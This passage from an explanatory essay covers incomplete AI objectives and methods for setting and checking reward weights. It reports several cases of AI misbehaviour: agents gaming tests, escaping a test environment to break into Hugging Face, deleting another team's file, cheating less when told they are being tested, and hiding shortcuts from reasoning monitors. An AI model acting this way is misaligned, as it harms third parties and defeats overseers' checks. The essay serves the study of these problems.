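A similar argument shows that welfare can fall below any level, however low. Among all the possible states of the world with at least a given level of welfare, one has the highest score. From that state, the system could again sacrifice a little of an omitted attribute to score higher, so the highest possible score lies outside this group. A system that keeps approaching that score must eventually leave the group, and welfare then falls below the given level.

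This second result needs two more conditions. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction must eventually become either impossible or bad for people. The second condition can hold when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less, or uses more resources, than the one before.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of these four attributes. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the sum of the attributes' squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, well-being is extremely hard, and quality and diversity are in between. The designers include only revenue and quality in the objective. Suppose each rewarded attribute starts at 1 and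 each omitted one at 7, and none can fall below zero.

| Each rewarded attribute | Each omitted attribute | Score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, a very small loss of diversity allows a gain in revenue seven times as large, so leaving diversity out of the objective does no harm. When all four attributes are at 5, the exchange is one for one. By the third row, the gain in revenue is only a seventh of the loss in diversity, but the score still rises. The designers were right at first that extra revenue was worth more than extra diversity, but the system kept trading diversity for revenue until that was no longer true.

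Welfare stops falling at 14.1 because no attribute can fall below zero here. Harm is also limited if the system stops early. If the system cannot affect the omitted attributes and its objective values the others correctly, every gain in score raises welfare. While there are spare resources, the system can also raise its score without reducing the omitted attributes. If pushing the world to extremes never becomes impossible or bad enough, at least one incomplete objective need not keep lowering welfare, though others still might.

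An objective that includes part of the real goal can also restrain the system. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents value both profit and a test score that the owners do not care about. When agents divert computing power to the test, firms need fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable. The agents then have less reason to divert more. This restraint weakens if diversion also increases the risk of an economy-wide loss that reduces profits but not test scores.

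### Gamed metrics in current AI systems

The networks in Pan and colleagues' study could act only inside small simulations. Current AI agents can search the internet and run programs, which gives them more ways to raise a score.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to make software run faster, in a task with known flaws. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test timed, which can reduce the recorded time even if users wait just as long. peralice describes the research as very tentative.

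Success rates can mislead too. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an audit by Cursor, which makes programming software. An AI auditor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at the programming problems in SWE-bench Pro, and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. By that count, only the other 37% of successes were evidence that the model could solve a problem nobody had solved before, although looking up an existing fix may be just what a customer wants.

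In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The test score did not include the harm to Hugging Face.

The newest models differ greatly in how often they game a test. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results from the safety firm Gray Swan, with rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model because the task specified free space but not the other team's needs, the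 omitted attribute, and both depended on the same disk.

A low cheating rate in a test may not mean a low rate in ordinary use. In one of peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the test measured agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

Google found a similar problem with what a model writes about its own behaviour. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the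 model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but it does not show that it caused the rise in shortcuts. A developer who judged the first run only by what the model wrote would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Gaming one metric may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* summarises a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to game programming tests also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious people. Black and colleagues (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. Their models consistently learned to game the tests but misbehaved less consistently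 in other ways.

### Constraints, limits and updates

The simplest remedy is a constraint. In the ramp example, suppose no car may wait more than five minutes. The tenth car then arrives after seven minutes, and the average trip takes 2.5 minutes, better than the original three. But to write this constraint, the designer has to foresee that a system might hold cars on the ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints merely replace the difficulty of writing a good objective with that of writing good constraints.

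Constraints also need enforcement. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, concludes that more training can make a system less safe when a monitor catches only some violations. Suppose finishing a task earns 10 points, and breaking a rule raises the chance of finishing from 60% to 90%. The monitor catches 10% of violations and deducts 20 points for each. Breaking the rule then gains three points on average and loses two in penalties, so training favours it. Catching 20% of violations would raise the average penalty to four points and remove the incentive, but the system may then learn to avoid detection.

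Another remedy is to keep the system close to behaviour that people already know to be acceptable. Laidlaw and colleagues subtracted from the score a penalty that grew as the system departed from that behaviour. In the traffic simulation, the best version roughly halved the total commute time of ordinary driving, which was 84% of the improvement from training directly on the goal. In the pandemic simulation, the best version achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. These figures may be optimistic, because the researchers chose the penalty strength that worked best on the real goal, which a designer often cannot measure.

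What the penalty restricts also matters. In the insulin simulation, penalising unusual doses prevented most of the harm from maximising the metric with no penalty, but the system still did no better than the known behaviour. It could give slightly less insulin than usual each time, and these small differences could add up to dangerous blood sugar levels. Penalising unusual combinations of blood sugar level and dose worked much better.

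Developers of language models commonly use the first kind of penalty, which keeps a model's choice of words close to an earlier version's. In Black and colleagues' experiments, models trained with such a penalty still learned to game the programming tests, and their written reasoning misleadingly described genuine attempts to solve the problems.

A third remedy is to update the objective as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work in their model. The designer rewards the attributes that currently add the most welfare for the resources they use, lets the system run briefly, and then chooses again. In the feed example, the designer would reward revenue and quality at first, but stop once all four attributes reached 5.

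They have not tested this method on a real system, and their proof depends on several assumptions. The designer must know how much each attribute currently matters, and the system must not interfere with the updates. The system must also reduce omitted attributes only as far as it needs to. Otherwise, it might destroy most of the feed's diversity for a tiny increase in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Finally, the system must change the world slowly enough for people to respond. A company that retrains its feed every week but measures users' well-being once a year would not meet that condition.

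## How can the weights in an AI objective be chosen and checked?

Designers of AI systems usually choose weights by trial and error, training a system, watching what it does and adjusting the weights until the behaviour looks right. They could instead base the weights on evidence about how much people will pay for different outcomes or which outcomes they prefer. Either way, they can check the formula by working out which trade-offs would raise its score. Researchers studying self-driving cars used this check and found formulas that gave a crash a higher score than staying parked.

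### Crashes that score better than parking

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers in which researchers trained cars to drive by reinforcement learning. Eight of the teams explained how they had chosen their reward functions. All eight had started with a weighted sum of measures such as progress and collisions, then changed the weights or the measures until they were satisfied with how the car drove.

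This process can catch obvious faults, because a team that sees its car driving in circles will change the formula. It is less likely to reveal how the formula weighs common benefits against rare disasters. Knox and colleagues therefore compared the scores for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. In seven of the nine papers that gave enough detail for the comparison, the reward function gave the crash the higher score. For example, if half a trip earns 50 points for progress and a crash loses 20, the crashed car finishes with 30 points and the parked car with none.

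A further test measures how much risk a formula accepts. Let A be the trip that ends in a crash, B staying parked and C a successful trip, and let G be the total score of each. Driving and parking have the same expected score when the chance of success, p, satisfies:

G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A)

Economists call this p an indifference point. Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip scores 100, a parked car scores 0 and a trip that ends in a crash scores −400. Then 0 = 100p − 400(1 − p), so p is 0.8. Driving scores better than parking as long as the car completes more than four trips in five. Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance:

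kilometres per crash = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × length of a trip

In the example, the car completes four trips for every one in which it crashes halfway, so it drives 45 kilometres per crash. To require a million kilometres per crash, the designer would have to lower the score of the crashed trip from −400 to about −10 million.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as those teenagers before parking scored better than driving. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply.

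A low crash penalty is useful early in training, when a car drives badly and a large penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves, so that the finished system has the right incentives.

### Has practice improved?

Later audits found the same habits outside driving. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward function. The researchers then asked 30 experts to write a reward function for a simple simulation, where an agent on a small grid must eat as often as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. Of these experts, 53% wrote reward functions that favoured behaviour significantly different from what they intended.

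The experts tended to score each situation by how good it looked, while the algorithm maximises the total score over time. If having drunk earns nearly as many points per step as having eaten, the agent may earn the most points by standing beside the water. In addition, 68% of the experts had fitted their reward function too closely to their own algorithm or settings. A good result after tuning may therefore be a poor guide to how the same weights will work in another system.

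Traffic engineers have also had trouble choosing weights. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) describes reward functions that combine measures such as queue length, waiting time and delay. The survey found no principled way to choose the weights, even though small changes in them could produce very different results. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) reached a similar conclusion about self-driving cars. Most of the papers it covered added the objectives together, with weights that were equal or tuned by hand. The only method it found for validating a reward function was the set of manual checks by Knox and colleagues.

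Language models can now do the trial and error by writing a reward function as code, training a system on it, reading the results and revising the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods and finds that most of the rewards are still weighted sums and that later rounds mainly tune the coefficients. High scores also came with harmful behaviour, so automating the search does not settle what the weights should be. One simulated robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

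### Putting every outcome in dollars

Knox and colleagues suggest a financial utility function, which converts every outcome into money and adds up the results. For a self-driving car, the designer lists everyone the car affects, estimates what each outcome is worth to them, using their willingness to pay where necessary, and trains the car to maximise the expected total. No weights remain to tune because every term is already in dollars. This method is common in tasks such as stock trading, where money is the goal, but Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had used it to train a self-driving car.

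Suppose a quieter route takes three minutes longer and uses ten cents more fuel, but lowers the chance of a $6,000 collision by 1 in 4,000. At $20 an hour, the delay costs $1. The lower risk is worth $1.50, so the quieter route is better by 40 cents.

This method works only if each outcome has a sound price and the prices can be added, and either condition can fail. A ride service that dropped every passenger halfway to their destination would achieve half the intended progress on average, and so would one that completed half its trips and cancelled the rest in advance, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the one that cancels. Breaking the law is also hard to price, because the penalties include fines, time in court and sometimes prison, and the police and courts bear costs too.

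The prices can also be wrong or unfair. If a survey understates the value of time by half, the objective will too. Prices based on willingness to pay give richer people more influence unless the designer applies distributional weights.

### Fitting weights to a later outcome

A company may know which long-term outcome it wants but be unable to wait for it. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution from a large recommendation system at Google. The long-term outcome was the number of people who use the product each day. Most experiments last a week or two, and few change that number enough to detect.

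The researchers combined several short-term metrics into a weighted sum and judged each set of weights on sensitivity and correlation. Sensitivity is the share of past experiments in which the sum changed by a statistically significant amount. Correlation is how closely the sum's short-term changes matched later changes in daily users. Among 70 individual metrics, the most sensitive tended to have the weakest correlation. The researchers therefore used a computer to search for the Pareto front, the sets of weights that no other set could beat on both measures, and chose one set from it.

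The weights were fitted to about 300 experiments and tested on more than 500 later ones. The new metric showed a significant change 8.5 times as often as the short-term count of daily users. When the number of daily users changed significantly in the long term, the new metric detected the change 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term count. The new metric never moved in the wrong direction in this test, and in other analyses it did so in under 1% of experiments.

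The method relies on future experiments resembling past ones, so the company refits the weights every five or six months. It also keeps some users on the old version of the product to check the combined long-term effect of the changes it has launched.

These weights measure how well a metric predicts the later outcome, which can be very different from how much people care about the metric. A metric may get a large weight because it reacts quickly, even if it reflects a minor annoyance. Zito and colleagues also don't claim that raising the metrics improves the later outcome. Daily use may itself be a poor guide to welfare, as in the model of tempting posts, and "long-term" here means only the last week of a 30-day experiment. The method is therefore better suited to deciding quickly which changes to launch than to estimating what an hour or an error is worth.

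### Learning weights from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two results they prefer than to assign numbers to either. The standard way to learn from such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the logit formula from the toll-road example with each result's total reward in place of V. If one result scores 3 and the other 2, the model predicts that people will prefer the first 73% of the time. A computer fits the weights to people's choices as before.

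Comparisons can also be used to check weights that a designer set by hand. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a score for how closely a reward function matches a person's comparisons. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs on which the two agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. If they agree on 12 pairs out of 15, the score is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. Scores range from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for a perfect match.

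The researchers asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad between two flags. Everyone saw an expert's preferences on 15 pairs of video clips and the total reward that their weights gave to each clip. Six of them also saw the agreement score. Systems trained with those six people's weights landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. With so few participants, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning was still laborious, with participants changing their weights an average of 44 times with the score and 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also developed an automated way to find weights that maximise the agreement.

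Learning weights from comparisons assumes that the judges can see everything that matters. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a small test in which two people rated videos of robots. For simple tasks such as pressing a button, their ratings of the robot's success had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score. For robots that assist patients, the correlation was only 0.36, perhaps because video does not show how hard a robot is pressing. Weights learned from such videos could fail to account for the force on a patient's arm.

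The weights also reflect the judgment of whoever made the comparisons, and in the spacecraft study that expert was one of the researchers. Unless the comparisons include prices, the weights cannot show how much money a better result is worth. Knox and colleagues add that nobody can fully verify a learned reward function without already knowing the right one, although designers can still test it, for example with the crash comparison.

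### Leaving the choice to a person

A designer can also keep the objectives apart, show what each possible compromise would achieve, and let someone choose. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, study a platform that wants both profit and welfare. It estimates a profit score and a welfare score for every item, and promotes the item if:

(1 − α) × profit + α × welfare ≥ 0

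The weight α runs from 0, which counts only profit, to 1, which counts only welfare. Suppose promoting a video would lower profit by one point and raise welfare by four. At α = 0.1, the weighted total is −0.9 + 0.4 = −0.5, so the platform does not promote it. At α = 0.25, the weighted total is −0.75 + 1 = 0.25, so the platform promotes it. Trying every value of α traces out the best available combinations of profit and welfare.

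This can reveal that improving one goal requires very little sacrifice of another. Using data on about 40,000 videos that YouTube had recommended, Rolf and colleagues found that a platform could raise average quality substantially and lose almost no engagement. A manager who saw only one combined score could easily miss this.

The method still needs a reliable estimate of welfare, which is usually harder to measure than profit. Rolf and colleagues prove that the loss per item from faulty scores is at most (1 − α) times the average error in profit plus α times the average error in welfare. If those errors are 0.2 and 2 points and α is 0.25, the loss is at most 0.65 points. Measuring welfare well helps the platform more when it gives welfare more weight.

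Someone also has to choose α eventually, which sets an exchange rate between profit and welfare. At α = 0.25, the platform gives up one point of profit for three points of welfare. But the person choosing can see the consequences first, and can choose again if conditions change. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car owner who changes the weight on fuel when fuel prices rise. This method works well for a few objectives, but ten objectives can produce thousands of combinations of weights, too many for anyone to compare sensibly.

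These methods can be combined. Money values are the best starting point for waiting time and fees, which people already trade against each other. Comparisons are more useful for qualities without a price, such as the tone of an answer. When a choice would benefit one group by harming another, someone accountable for the decision should see the alternatives and choose between them.

### A fast service and a steady one

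Suppose a company must choose between two AI services that give equally good answers. Service A costs $0.30 per answer, with a mean wait of 4 minutes and a standard deviation of 1 minute. Service B costs $1.00 per answer, with a mean wait of 2 minutes and a standard deviation of 3 minutes.

If we consider only the mean wait, B saves two minutes for 70 cents, or 35 cents a minute, so it is better for anyone who values their time at more than $21 an hour.

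B is also much less predictable. With a reliability ratio of 0.7, each minute of standard deviation is as bad as 0.7 minutes of average waiting:

A: 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 4.7 equivalent minutes

B: 2 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.1 equivalent minutes

B now saves only 0.6 equivalent minutes for the same 70 cents. That is $1.17 a minute, so the threshold rises to $70 an hour. It is very sensitive to the reliability ratio:

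| Reliability ratio | A, equivalent minutes | B, equivalent minutes | B is better if an hour is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | $21 |
| 0.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 | $35 |
| 0.7 | 4.7 | 4.1 | $70 |
| 0.9 | 4.9 | 4.7 | $210 |
| 1 or more | 5.0 or more | 5.0 or more | never better |

Small's range for car travel, 0.8 to 1.3, would put the threshold at $105 or make B the worse choice at any value of time. The company should therefore learn more about how its users feel about delays before it spends money on estimating their value of time precisely.

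It should also look at the distribution of waits. B would have exactly this mean and standard deviation if it took one minute nine times out of ten and 11 minutes otherwise. For a user with no deadline, only the average matters, and the threshold stays at $21. A user who can start early, but for whom a late minute is 19 times as bad as an early one, has to allow 11 minutes for B. Nine times out of ten, her answer then arrives ten minutes before she needs it. If an early minute is half as bad as a minute of waiting, this adds 0.9 × 10 × 0.5 = 4.5 equivalent minutes to the average wait of two minutes, for a total of 6.5. For A, the total is about 5.0 if its waits follow a bell curve, so she should choose A even if both services cost the same.

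### Checking the weights before and after launch

The designer should first divide the weights by one another to find the implied exchange rates, then ask whether anyone would accept them. Weights that look reasonable in a list may look absurd when expressed as an exchange rate, such as 45 kilometres per crash. For rare outcomes, the indifference test provides the same check.

The designer should also check whether the formula counts one harm twice. Knox and colleagues describe a reward function that penalises both collisions and repair costs. If a crash causes $5,000 of damage to the car and $20,000 of harm to other people, a collision penalty of $25,000 already covers both. A separate charge for the repairs would raise the total to $30,000. The designer can fix this by limiting the collision penalty to the harm to others. Traffic signal rewards that add queue length, waiting time and delay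 have a similar problem, because one stationary car can increase all three. An AI objective that includes both the standard deviation of the wait and a penalty for late answers counts lateness twice, because the reliability ratio already accounts for it.

When a weight is uncertain, the designer can test a range of values, as in the table above. The exact weight matters only if the decision changes within the plausible range, in which case that weight is worth studying further. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticises researchers for testing only a few handmade variants of their rewards. The results of Booth and colleagues suggest also varying the training algorithm and its settings, since weights that work with one algorithm or setting may fail with another.

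Reporting results separately for each group can reveal losses that don't show in an average. Suppose everyone who uses the two services values time at $40 an hour. Four fifths have no deadline, and the rest are like the user who must not be late. Switching everyone from A to B makes the first group 63 cents better off per answer and the second about $1.68 worse off. The average is a gain of 17 cents, so a company that looked only at the average would switch. It could do better by offering both services. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that even a plain accuracy rate involves a judgment about how to weight users, because it gives every user's correct answer the same value.

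The designer should re-estimate the weights and the outcomes after launch, because the system can change the conditions it was built for. If B became popular and heavy traffic raised its standard deviation from 3 to 4 minutes, its equivalent wait at a ratio of 0.7 would rise from 4.1 to 4.8 minutes. It would then be worse than A at any value of time. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) mentions a case in Los Gatos, California, where routing software sent so many drivers along a shortcut that it congested the town's roads.

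Gilbert and colleagues propose that developers keep a public "reward report" for each system. The report would cover what the system optimises, why the designers chose that objective and what evidence would show they were wrong. Developers would update it whenever the system or its effects change. A weight picked for convenience would then be less likely to go unexamined for years.

### Should some things be constraints instead of prices?

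Many people object to putting a price on safety. If an objective gives a life a price, the system will accept a death in exchange for enough saved minutes. Several driving researchers would rather rank the objectives than weight them. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that a hierarchy suits driving better than weights set by experts. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) makes a related criticism of rewards written by language models, which still merge every objective into a single number.

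Abouelazm and colleagues describe the strictest way to rank objectives, lexicographic ordering. The system compares its options on the most important objective and considers the next one only to break a tie. If safety ranks above comfort, no gain in comfort can make up for any loss of safety. But a moving car always carries some risk, so a car that always put safety first would never move. In practice, designers add thresholds. One system in the review ranks lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort, and sets an acceptable level for each, which someone has to tune by hand. Another limitation is that two objectives cannot share the same rank.

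Governments faced this problem long before self-driving cars, because they have to decide how much to spend on crash barriers and safer junctions. Many use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $116 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent an average of one death among them, without knowing whose. Knox and colleagues cite that figure as the US Department of Transportation's value for 2020. It does not measure what any particular person's life is worth, and hardly anyone would accept that amount in exchange for certain death.

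Suppose a cautious driving mode makes each trip two minutes longer, which costs 67 cents if time is valued at $20 an hour. If the mode lowers the chance of a death by 1 in 10 million per trip, it costs $6.7 million per death prevented, and the car should use it. If it lowers the chance by only 1 in 50 million, it costs about $33 million per death prevented, and the same money would probably save more lives elsewhere. A rule that required the cautious mode in both cases would imply that preventing a death is worth at least $33 million, even if nobody had calculated that figure when writing the rule.

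Pricing outcomes in dollars can also produce much stricter weights than designers choose by instinct. If a successful 10-kilometre trip is worth $10 and a fatal crash costs $11.6 million, driving scores better than parking only if the car averages more than 11.6 million kilometres per fatal crash. Even that threshold may be too lenient, because the alternative to a self-driving car is often a careful human driver rather than a parked car.

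The objection is stronger where no sound price exists or where the price measures the wrong thing. Willingness to pay for small risks cannot justify driving at a particular pedestrian, and a fine is not a fee for permission to break the law. Constraints also give some protection when a powerful system might exploit a mistake in a price. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend rulebooks, which rank rules by priority without weighting them, so a car may cross a lane marking to avoid a cyclist. A designer can use such rules to exclude what the car must not do, and prices to choose among the remaining routes and speeds.
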